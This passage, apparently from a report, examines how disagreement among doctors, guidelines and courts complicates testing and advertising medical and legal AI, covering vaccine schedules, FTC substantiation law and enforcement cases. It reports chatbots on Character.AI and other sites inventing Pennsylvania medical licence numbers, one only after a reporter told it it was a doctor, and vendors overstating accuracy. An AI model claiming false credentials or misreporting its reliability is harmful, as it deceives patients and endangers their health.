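On 16 March, federal judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts. He also set aside earlier votes by the CDC's vaccine advisory panel, including the one on hepatitis B for newborns (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The Trump administration did not appeal those parts of the ruling. In August the president signed an order recommending vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, but the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026) explains that such an order can't change the schedule. Only the CDC's director can change it, after an open meeting of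 the advisory panel. The July 2025 schedule therefore remained in force.

| Source | Status in autumn 2026 | COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy one-year-old | Hepatitis B vaccine for a newborn whose mother tested negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAP schedule | Current | Recommended | Recommended at birth |
| Federal schedule, July 2025 | In force | Parents and clinician decide | Recommended at birth |
| Federal schedule, January 2026 | Blocked by the court | Parents and clinician decide | Parents and clinician decide |

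The disease totals are harder to compare than the answers to such questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) puts the CDC's earlier total at 18 diseases, while Mosbergen counts 17 before the January cut and 16 on the schedule in force, which omits COVID-19.

The administration's case rests on a comparison with other rich countries. The White House's order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), cites a federal assessment that found the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any of them. The AAP's president, Andrew Racine, replied that no new evidence justifies significant changes. The strength of the administration's case depends largely on whether another country's schedule is a good guide to what American children need. For example, a country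 that identifies nearly every mother with hepatitis B before she gives birth has less to gain from vaccinating every newborn against it.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham simulated the effects of the hepatitis B policies on 3.6 million babies over 20 years. According to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*, they estimated that chronic infections would increase by 19% if the first dose were delayed to two months, and by 83% if the decision were left to parents and clinicians. Under the second policy, 1.8 million people, about half the group, would still be unprotected at age 20. The result therefore depends heavily on how many families would skip the vaccine if given a choice, which is hard to predict.

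Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many pediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for reliable information, and some are writing their own. A panel of pediatricians recruited today would therefore probably grade by the AAP's schedule. A vendor could call the resulting system "aligned with physicians", and a competitor could call a different one "aligned with federal guidelines". The two systems would give a parent different advice on the COVID-19 question.

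### A chatbot that answers only from official sources

The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok helped develop it, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026). On the day of the launch, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

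Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, promptly put 37 questions to the chatbot for CBS News, on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported that it got some right and some wrong. Gounder is an internist, epidemiologist and infectious disease specialist, so she is well qualified to judge answers about vaccines. But one reviewer can't produce an agreement rate, and she judged whether the answers were true, not whether they reproduced what the government says, as the site promises.

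An answer can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In November 2025 the CDC changed its web page on autism to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. A chatbot that repeated this would be faithful to its source. But large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, and almost any infectious disease specialist would mark the answer wrong, so the choice of reviewer matters little for that question.

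It matters much more for the one-year-old. "Decide with your child's clinician" accurately describes the federal schedule, but a pediatrician who follows the AAP could mark it wrong, or at least incomplete. A fairer test would judge separately whether each answer reported the official source correctly and whether that source was medically sound. The second judgment would need a named standard, such as the AAP's schedule, or several reviewers who don't all rely on the same body.

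Even "official government sources" contradict each other. The White House recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, while the federal schedule in force covers 16. A chatbot restricted to official sources could quote either, so a parent would need to know that only the federal schedule went through the legal process.

The government can also change the chatbot's behaviour quickly. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted the president's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions. The change concerned politics rather than health, but Gounder published her results the day after the launch, so they describe the chatbot as it was then.

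### Would dated guidelines settle the matter?

Mutisya and colleagues have proposed basing medical tests on guidelines instead of individual doctors' opinions. As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise the argument, tests that rely on expert opinion rather than "version-controlled clinical practice guidelines" may amplify disagreement. With version control, each edition has a date and earlier editions remain available, so anyone can check which text a criterion came from.

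The proposal would probably raise agreement between graders. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend the COVID-19 vaccine for the one-year-old. Two doctors with different views of the vaccine could reasonably disagree about whether that criterion belongs in the test. If it instead requires the answer to report what the AAP's August 2026 schedule recommends, both doctors can check the schedule, even if they still disagree about the vaccine.

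Dating each criterion also prevents one kind of unfair grading. If a tester in February 2026 had used a hepatitis B criterion taken from the July 2025 schedule, a system that gave the current federal advice would have failed. The tester could have seen why if the criterion was dated.

But the latest edition isn't always the valid one. After Murphy's ruling, the July 2025 schedule was in force again and the newer one was not, so a system that looked only for the most recent federal document would have used the wrong schedule. Someone has to record each edition's legal status as well as its date.

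Naming an institution doesn't provide a stable standard either. Kennedy removed all 17 members of the CDC's advisory panel and chose replacements, who then voted to weaken recommendations their predecessors had made. Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored a legal requirement for balance and had appointed "distinctly unqualified" people. The administration is appealing the part of the ruling that blocks 13 appointees, and in October some of the appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had justified it. Whoever wins, a criterion based on "CDC recommendations" can change when the panel's members change, even if the evidence hasn't. It can also fall behind new evidence, because the panel can't issue new recommendations without a quorum, and by early October it had not met since the ruling.

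Guidelines can conflict without any political dispute. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set a general target of below 130/80 for people treated for high blood pressure. In 2022 the American Academy of Family Physicians recommended a standard target of below 140/90. A patient whose blood pressure is 134/82 on treatment meets the second target but not the first. The family physicians gave more weight to the side effects of stronger treatment and less to the extra heart attacks it might prevent. Individual doctors disagree about acceptable risk in much the same way. A test based on either guideline would treat one body's judgment about that risk as the correct answer.

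The choice of guideline, like the choice of experts, can decide which system scores higher. If two bodies disagree on ten of 100 questions about children's vaccines, a system that always follows one of them scores 100% by that body's guideline and 90% by the other's. Two vendors whose systems follow different bodies could therefore each advertise a perfect score.

To find out which body a model follows, testers should ask it only the ten questions on which the guidelines differ. They should repeat each question many times without naming either body. They could then change the state where the user lives, the date or the parent's apparent attitude to vaccines and see whether the answers change. If a model gives the AAP's answer to a worried parent and the federal answer to a sceptical one, its vendor can't claim that it follows either body.

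Guidelines also leave a lot of medicine to judgment, as the dispute over Mount Sinai's guideline-based answer key showed. Few guidelines specify how a chatbot should phrase a warning or how many questions it should ask before giving advice. Where guidelines do cover a question, basing a test on them is still an improvement, because readers can see which standard the vendor chose.

### When the answer depends on the court

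Lawyers are used to conflicting authorities. Each regional federal appeals court in the United States binds the lower federal courts in its area. If two appeals courts interpret a rule differently, both interpretations remain in force until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the question.

Attorney-client privilege provides an example. It lets a client keep confidential legal advice from an opponent in a lawsuit, but company lawyers often mix legal and business advice in the same email. Suppose an in-house lawyer emails the chief executive about closing a factory. Most of the email is about costs, but a substantial part explains what employment law requires. A former worker later sues under federal law and demands a copy.

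In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a case about a company's internal investigation, the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C. held that attorney-client privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes of a communication. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, asked whether legal advice was the primary purpose, and declined to adopt the broader test in that case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal of the Ninth Circuit's decision, then dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding which test is correct.

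The factory email is therefore probably privileged in Washington and probably not in San Francisco. An AI that labels it "privileged" could satisfy a panel of Washington lawyers and fail with a panel from San Francisco, even though neither panel made a mistake. The answer could change even within San Francisco, because a federal court there would generally apply California's rules on privilege if the worker sued only under California law.

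The answer also depends on which side the client is on. The company's lawyer would argue for the broader test and the worker's lawyer for the narrower one, and each would reject a brief that the other considered excellent. "Lawyer-approved" could even truthfully describe different advice to the same client at different times. Before any lawsuit, a careful lawyer would tell the company to put legal advice in a separate email and assume that the narrower test applies, because it can't know where someone will sue it. Once the worker had sued in Washington, the same lawyer would claim privilege for the existing email.

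Bar associations also disagree about lawyers' own conduct. A draft contract sent as a word-processing file may contain deleted text or comments that the sender forgot to remove. The American Bar Association (ABA) ethics committee concluded in 2006 that its model rules do not specifically prohibit a lawyer from looking at this hidden material. The New York State Bar Association's committee had concluded in 2001 that lawyers may not use software to examine it secretly. The disagreement is a problem for AI tools that review contracts, because a tool might automatically extract the hidden text and include it in a summary before the lawyer has considered whether to look. A panel that follows the ABA opinion might praise the tool for being thorough, even though using it could create an ethics problem for a New York lawyer.

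### What a vendor can do

The simplest course is to pick one authority and name it. A vendor could advertise that its system follows the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) schedule of August 2026, and anyone with a copy could check. The vendor would also have to say how quickly it updates the system, since *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) says the schedule is based on "ongoing review" of recent data. It could not claim to follow US medical guidance in general. Parents who trust the federal schedule more would at least know that the system doesn't follow it.

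A vendor could instead have its chatbot present both positions. For the one-year-old, the chatbot would explain that the AAP recommends the vaccine and that the federal schedule leaves the choice to the parent and clinician. The vendor could then claim that its system reports the main positions accurately, but not that it gives a pediatrician's advice, because most pediatricians would make a recommendation.

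This approach can also make a weak position look as well supported as a strong one. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* reports that a 2026 audit in BMJ Open examined 250 answers from five chatbots and criticised "false balance between scientific and non-scientific information". A vendor therefore needs a rule for deciding when to present both sides. Doing so is clearly justified for blood-pressure targets, since both bodies relied on clinical trials but weighed the benefits and side effects differently. It is not justified for the claim that vaccines cause autism, even if a government web page leaves that claim open. Hepatitis B vaccination is a harder case. If a chatbot presented vaccination at birth and a later dose as equally good, and many parents then delayed, the simulation suggests that more children would develop chronic infections.

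The last option is to adapt the answer to the place and the user. A legal AI should do this whenever it can, because the correct answer depends on the law of the relevant court. Before it classifies the factory email, it should ask which court will hear the case and whether the claim is federal. If the user doesn't know, it should explain the split and advise the company to plan for the narrower test. The vendor could then claim that the system's answers reflect the law of particular courts on a particular date. To support that claim, it would need to have tested the system on each court's law, because a national average could hide poor results in one state.

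Adapting to location makes less sense in medicine. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) finds that states are increasingly separating their vaccine policies from federal recommendations, so a parent's location can affect which vaccines a school requires. But hepatitis B is just as dangerous in one state as in another. A medical chatbot should use the parent's location to explain local requirements, but should not change its account of the evidence to suit the state's politics or the parent's.

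A chatbot that advises parents should probably follow one named body by default and mention any serious conflict with another. For the one-year-old, it would recommend the vaccine, attribute the recommendation to the AAP and add that the federal schedule leaves the decision to the family and their clinician. A parent could act on that answer and would also know whom to ask for a different one.

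## When is a claim of professional quality deceptive in law?

A US company can break the law by advertising that its AI is as good as a doctor, even if nobody proves the claim false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal regulator of advertising, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A vendor that first tests its AI after receiving a complaint has already broken this rule, even if the results support the claim.

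Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the product, the kind of claim, the benefit to consumers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. A false claim about an AI that renews blood thinners could kill someone, so the vendor needs better evidence than the maker of a tool that drafts cover letters.

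An advertiser that claims a level of proof must have at least that much proof. The policy statement's examples of such claims include "tests prove" and "doctors recommend". In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a case about health claims for pomegranate juice, the federal appeals court for Washington, D.C. distinguished claims that cite particular evidence from vaguer claims of scientific proof. OpenAI's statement that physicians rated 99.6% of responses as safe and accurate cites particular evidence, so OpenAI needs to have those ratings. "Clinically validated" is vaguer, so by the court's reasoning, a vendor that uses the phrase needs evidence that would satisfy the relevant scientific community. This standard is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a drink, because researchers have not agreed on what a validation study of medical AI should include.

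POM had also advertised a small study that found a benefit to the arteries without mentioning larger studies that found none. A vendor whose AI beat doctors on one panel's test and lost on another's would take a similar risk by advertising only the win.

### Which of the four claims are factual?

Advertisers do not need evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court found that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim once Papa John's ran it alongside ads comparing the companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

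Most claims about professional quality are more specific than the pizza slogan:

| Kind of claim | Example | Fact or puffery? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | "Built with physicians" | Fact |
| Concordance | "99% consistent with clinicians" | Fact |
| Superiority | "Outscored doctors" | Fact if it refers to a test; "better care" alone may be puffery |
| Standard | "Meets the standard of care" | Usually a mixture of fact and opinion |

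A literally true claim can still be deceptive, because the FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement makes. "Built with physicians" is true if physicians helped, but if reasonable patients take it to mean that physicians approve of the answers, the vendor needs evidence for that too. The FTC judges the impression from the viewpoint of the intended audience. A law firm's technology buyer may know that "built by lawyers" is little evidence of a low error rate, while someone with chest pain may not consider who evaluated the product or what they evaluated.

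"Fiduciary-Grade AI" is harder to classify. Thomson Reuters could argue that lawyers know there is no such official grade and treat the name as a slogan. A competitor could reply that "grade" suggests an external standard and that Thomson Reuters' four published pillars turn the slogan into something buyers can check. The competitor's argument seems stronger for the pillars than for the name, because whether the tool uses authoritative legal content is a question of fact, while nobody can measure how fiduciary software is.

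In 2025 the National Advertising Division, a US industry self-regulatory body that reviews disputed advertisements, considered Microsoft's claim that large majorities of Copilot users were more productive. Microsoft's evidence was a survey in which users reported feeling more productive. The Division found that the survey supported a claim about users' perceptions but not an objective claim about productivity, and recommended that Microsoft change or drop the claim. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose evidence is a panel's ratings could advertise that doctors rated the answers as safe, but would also need evidence that the doctors' ratings predict harm to advertise that the answers are safe.

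### When experts vouch for a product

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) set out separate rules for expert endorsements. The guides interpret the law rather than adding to it, but the FTC may act against advertisers who ignore them. An endorsement is any advertising message that consumers are likely to think reflects the views or findings of someone other than the advertiser.

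It is unclear whether every claim that professionals participated counts as an endorsement. In one of the guides' examples, an actor mentions that exercise physiologists at a leading university designed a fitness machine. The actor isn't endorsing the machine, but the example leaves open whether the physiologists are. "Built with physicians" is unclear in the same way, since a physician can help build something without recommending it. A statement that physicians rated the answers as safe is much more likely to be an endorsement, because it reports their findings.

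An expert endorser must have the expertise that the advertisement implies. If an advertisement for a hearing aid features a "doctor", consumers will assume the doctor knows about hearing, and they will be misled if the doctor doesn't. Advertising an AI's heart advice as clinician-validated would be similarly misleading if the clinicians were dermatologists. The expert must also have examined the product at least as thoroughly as someone with that expertise would normally need to in order to support the endorsement. A physician who has read 50 answers about rashes may have done enough to endorse the AI's advice on rashes, but not the whole product.

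The guides come closest to addressing disagreement in their rule on organisations. Consumers expect a group's judgment to be free of "subjective factors that vary from individual to individual", so an organisation must reach its endorsement through a process that fairly reflects its collective judgment. A panel hired by a vendor may not count as an organisation under the rule, but the reasoning still applies. Readers who see "260 physicians" will probably assume that the group has balanced out individual quirks, which it can't do when only two physicians review each answer.

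The same rule limits an organisation's choice of test. If a chiropractic association endorses a mattress on the basis of its own standards, it must have adopted them beforehand and designed them for mattresses in general rather than for the advertised model. No such rule prevents an AI vendor from evaluating itself against its own benchmark.

The guides also cover products that change after someone endorses them. If a paint company changes its formula, for example, it must ask a contractor who endorsed the old paint whether the endorsement still holds. AI companies replace their models far more often than paint companies change their formulas, and most of the clinicians' test calls that Hippocratic AI advertises involved earlier models. If readers take those calls as an endorsement of the current model, the company needs good reason to believe that the clinicians would still approve of it.

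An advertiser must disclose that a doctor in its television advertisement owns part of the company or takes a percentage of sales, but it need not disclose an ordinary fee, because consumers expect the doctor to receive one. The ownership rule would matter if Doctronic presented its urgent-care study as the finding of independent experts, since all eight authors own shares in the company.

The guides also describe a dermatologist who calls an acne treatment "clinically proven" after reading a sound study, unaware that the company has withheld a larger and better one that found no significant improvement. The company is liable, but the dermatologist isn't. An AI vendor could likewise be liable if it showed a well-known doctor one panel's favourable ratings and withheld a larger panel's unfavourable ones.

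### The robot lawyer that no lawyer tested

The FTC's case against DoNotPay is the clearest example of an unsupported claim. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company advertised that its "AI lawyer" could draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts, prepare complaints for small claims court and challenge speeding tickets.

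The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its system worked at the level of a human lawyer and never hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the legal features. According to the FTC, the order, which became final in early 2025, also bars the company from claiming without evidence that it can substitute for any professional service.

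DoNotPay could not defend its "robot lawyer" slogan as puffery. The phrase is fanciful, but consumers who read that the robot lawyer could write an ironclad contract would reasonably expect the contract to hold up. The surrounding claims made the slogan specific, much as the comparisons did for Papa John's slogan.

Because DoNotPay had no evidence, the case did not settle how much would have been enough. If the company had asked three lawyers to compare 100 of its demand letters with letters from human lawyers, and two had judged the AI's letters at least as good, that would have been some evidence of quality. But if the dissenting lawyer had found that a third of the AI's letters cited the wrong state's law, the FTC could fairly have asked why the company relied on the majority. The company would have had a good answer if the dissenter had only wanted a firmer tone.

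In a later case, the company had tested its product, but on the wrong thing. In 2025 the FTC charged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, with advertising 98% accuracy when the tool had been trained mainly on academic writing. In independent tests on general content, it was right only 53% of the time. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims it had no evidence for. Medical and legal vendors run the same risk when they test a product on one task and advertise it for another.

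### One severe error in 100,000

The Texas attorney general settled allegations of inaccurate advertising with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold AI for drafting summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the AI and that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

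After an investigation, the state's attorney general found the severe hallucination rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. In the 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed that if it advertises such a metric, it will disclose the metric's meaning and how it was calculated. It can instead hire an independent auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The terms last five years. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

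A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of less than 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. Even if the advertised rate were right, there could still be up to 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries.

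The figure also depends on what reviewers call severe. Suppose ten summaries in every 100,000 wrongly state that a patient is allergic to penicillin. One doctor might call this error severe, because a patient with a serious infection could receive a less effective drug. Another might call it minor, because the hospital would check the allergy before choosing a treatment. The rate of severe errors would be 10 in 100,000 by the first doctor's judgment and zero by the second's, so whether the company's claim is true could depend on which doctor reviewed the summaries. A proper account of the calculation would have to include who decided which errors were severe and what happened when reviewers disagreed.

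This makes the Texas settlement more useful than the DoNotPay order when professionals disagree, even though the settlement binds only Pieces and sets no precedent. The attorney general did not have to choose between the two doctors. Hospitals that know the definition can decide for themselves whether they agree with it.

### A chatbot with a false licence number

Some claims, such as having a medical licence, leave experts nothing to disagree about. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets users create and talk to fictional characters. A state investigator had searched for "psychiatry" and found "Emilie", described as a doctor of psychiatry. The chatbot offered to do a psychiatric assessment, said it had a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave an invented licence number, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). It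 also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London and seven years' experience. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on the state's Medical Practice Act. As Cooley explains, the Act forbids claiming to be authorised to practise medicine, as well as practising it without a licence. The state therefore doesn't have to show that Emilie's advice was bad. Emilie's claim to hold a licence would be false even if psychiatrists approved all of the advice.

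Character.AI replies that its characters are fictional, and that it tells users this in the chat and warns them not to rely on characters for professional advice. The disclaimer is relevant because people do role-play with these chatbots. But it is hard to reconcile with a specific licence number, which is what a worried user would ask for to find out whether the disclaimer applied. Cooley also warns that regulators may use a company's disclaimers as evidence that it knew about the law.

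*Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five role-playing and companion sites besides Character.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when journalists prompted them. One, on Replika, at first said it couldn't give medical advice, and gave a number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test.

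Pennsylvania asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply before trial. WHP 580's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for states enforcing their regulatory powers, so the filing does not necessarily stop Pennsylvania's lawsuit.

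### Does California forbid "doctor-level" AI?

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, concerns the same kind of deception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) gives the example of a Character.AI chatbot called "Therapist" that introduced itself as a licensed counsellor. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) makes the state's existing prohibitions on falsely using medical titles enforceable against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also bans any term in an AI's advertising or functions that implies that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Each use is a separate violation, and licensing boards can seek court orders to stop it.

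Some law firms have suggested that AB 489 reaches further, to phrases such as "doctor-level", "clinician-guided" and "expert-backed", none of which appears in the statute. Epstein Becker Green wrote before the bill passed that these phrases might become riskier unless licensed practitioners took part in developing the product. Smith Anderson's *AI in Healthcare Faces New Guardrails Under California’s AB 489* describes the law as restricting them unless licensed professionals genuinely support the product.

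The wording of the law probably doesn't prohibit "doctor-level" by itself. Calling software doctor-level compares it with a doctor, which if anything implies that it isn't one. The phrase could still be a violation in some contexts, such as beside a photograph of a person in a white coat with a name and the letters "M.D." "Clinician-guided" is riskier because it is ambiguous. A patient could take it to mean that a clinician is supervising the conversation, even if clinicians only wrote the rules a year ago.

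The phrase "AI doctor", which Doctronic uses, is harder still. Readers can tell from "AI" that no human is involved, but California's older rules restrict the title "doctor". Cooley reports that a new Delaware law bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse". A Delaware regulator would therefore have a simpler case against an AI that called itself a doctor, although a company might argue that the law covers only what the AI calls itself, not what advertisements call it.

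A phrase that AB 489 allows can still be illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) notes that the state already prohibits untrue or misleading advertising in general. If a company calls its AI doctor-level and the AI gives much worse advice than doctors do, false advertising law fits better than AB 489, because the deception is about the AI's quality rather than its identity. The state would then have to establish what a doctor's level is, and would again have to deal with the experts' disagreements.

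A claim can also change how the government classifies the product. According to Cooley, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the agency uses advertising as evidence of that intent. A vendor that advertises "diagnoses as accurately as your doctor" may therefore struggle to argue that it sells only general information.

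### Suits by patients and clients

Private plaintiffs have begun to use some of these laws. The family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended a mixture of drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that one claim relies on California's ban on AI whose advice appears to come from a licensed person. OpenAI responded that the conversations took place on an earlier version and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

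In July a pastor named Winters sued over a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs, alleging that ChatGPT had diagnosed a different condition and told him that his symptoms weren't serious. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, his claims include unauthorised practice of medicine and breach of the new California law, AB 489. He may have trouble with the AB 489 claim because his injury occurred in July 2025, almost six months before the law took effect, and the statute gives enforcement to licensing boards without mentioning private lawsuits. Two more suits followed in October. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers one by a man who says that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers the other, by parents who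 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

Similar disputes have arisen over legal work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Accused in Chicago Lawsuit of Acting as Unlicensed Legal Advisor* (2026) reports that an insurer, Nippon Life, accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence by helping a former claimant reopen a settled case. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a complaint closer to a false advertising case, in which a California business owner accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's ability to give reliable legal advice.

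Most of these suits concern what the chatbot told one person, not how OpenAI advertised its work with physicians. They could still test the advertising indirectly, because a company that promotes the work of hundreds of physicians and then tells a court that nobody should use the product in place of a doctor has to explain why both statements are fair. It can do that if it presented the product from the start as a supplement to medical care, but a patient who saw only the advertisement may not have understood it that way.

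### When experts disagree in good faith

The outcomes of the enforcement cases did not depend on competent experts drawing different conclusions from the same evidence. A US appeals court considered that kind of disagreement in *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013). ONY makes a drug that helps premature babies breathe. A competitor paid for a study of hospital records, and the resulting journal article concluded that babies who received the competitor's drug were less likely to die. ONY sued for false advertising, arguing that the article left out relevant data and ignored contrary research.

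ONY lost. The court held that scientific conclusions are closer to opinion than fact for this purpose if scientists legitimately disagree about the subject, the data are not fraudulent and the authors describe their data and methods accurately. Judges are poorly placed to settle ongoing scientific disputes, and other scientists can reply in print. The competitor could also promote the article's conclusions, since ONY had not shown that the competitor's promotional material misrepresented them.

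The protection depends on whether readers can see how researchers reached their conclusion. In *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014), another appeals court refused to extend it to advertisements. PlastiPure had told customers that a rival's plastic released chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen. Scientists disagreed about the tests, but PlastiPure's marketing left out the data and caveats that a journal article would include. The court upheld a verdict that the claims were false.

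An AI vendor that publishes a full study of its system, including who graded the answers and how, could therefore expect legal protection against a competitor who disagrees with the study's conclusion. The vendor could expect much less protection if it reduced that conclusion to "meets the standard of care" on its home page.

A vendor might try to avoid the problem by presenting its claim as an opinion, such as "We believe our AI meets the standard of care." The Supreme Court considered such a statement in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about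 how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would assume, for example, that the company had consulted a lawyer.

The Court also said that a company need not mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues approved, because investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion. But the company may have to mention that its lawyers advised against the practice or that the government took the opposite view.

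Applied to seven doctors reviewing a medical AI, this reasoning would give roughly the following results:

| What the vendor knew when it stated its belief | Would leaving it out mislead? |
|---|---|
| No doctor had reviewed the answers | Yes, because readers would assume that one had |
| Six doctors approved and one had minor doubts | Probably not |
| Four doctors approved and three thought the answers unsafe | Probably yes |
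| Six approved, but the only cardiologist called the heart advice dangerous | Probably yes for claims about heart advice |
| All seven approved, but they own shares in the company | Possibly, if readers would assume that they were independent |

The six-to-one rows show why counting votes isn't enough. The junior lawyer's doubts mattered little partly because the others knew more, but the cardiologist knows more about hearts than the six who outvoted them.

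*Omnicare* concerned a document that companies must file when they sell shares, and courts would not automatically apply the ruling to an advertisement. Investors expect more care from such a filing than from a home page. But under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, an advertising claim phrased as an opinion is similarly deceptive if it misrepresents the basis for the opinion or the expert's qualifications. Patients are also less likely than investors to discover dissent on their own.

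The claim that an AI "meets the standard of care" is also hard to interpret because the standard allows for disagreement. In malpractice law, it means roughly what a reasonably careful clinician would do in the circumstances. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that when competent medical opinion is divided, a doctor isn't liable for following a treatment that a considerable number of respected professionals support. An AI could therefore meet the standard while giving advice that most doctors would not give, and two AIs could meet it while contradicting each other. A vendor that relied on this rule would be claiming only that a respectable body of doctors would defend each answer, and few patients would take the phrase to mean only that. An average score couldn't establish even this claim, because the standard applies to each patient's care separately.

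Regulators have occasionally required advertisers to disclose that experts disagree. In the 1970s an egg industry group advertised that no scientific evidence linked eating eggs to heart disease. The FTC found this deceptive and ordered the group to disclose, when discussing the evidence, that many medical experts believed otherwise. In *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. FTC* (1977), an appeals court upheld the finding but softened the order. The group had to say that experts disagreed and that it was presenting its own side, but it did not have to argue the other side's case.

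### Could AI claims work like food labels?

US food law has a more developed system for handling expert disagreement. Since 1990, a food label may claim that a nutrient reduces the risk of a disease only if there is "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts that the evidence supports the claim. The FDA decides whether there is enough agreement and does not require unanimity.

In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), supplement makers challenged the FDA's refusal to allow four claims, including one that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The FDA had argued that the claims would mislead consumers because they lacked significant agreement. The appeals court in Washington ruled that, under the First Amendment, the FDA could not ban a claim outright if a disclaimer could prevent the deception. It suggested, for example, adding that the evidence was inconclusive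 because existing studies had tested foods rather than supplements. The FDA could still ban claims that no disclaimer would cure, and the court suggested that these might include claims with more evidence against them than for them.

The FDA has since allowed "qualified health claims", which come with a statement of how strong the evidence is. Some are so heavily qualified that companies seem to have little reason to use them. In 2005 the agency allowed a claim about green tea and breast cancer only with an explanation that one weak study suggested a benefit, two others did not, and a benefit was highly unlikely.

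An AI vendor could qualify a claim in the same way: "Most physicians who reviewed these answers considered them safe, but one in five disagreed about advice on chest pain." This would be more informative than "clinically validated" and would let the vendor keep a truthful claim that a stricter rule might forbid. A regulator also would not have to decide which doctors are right.

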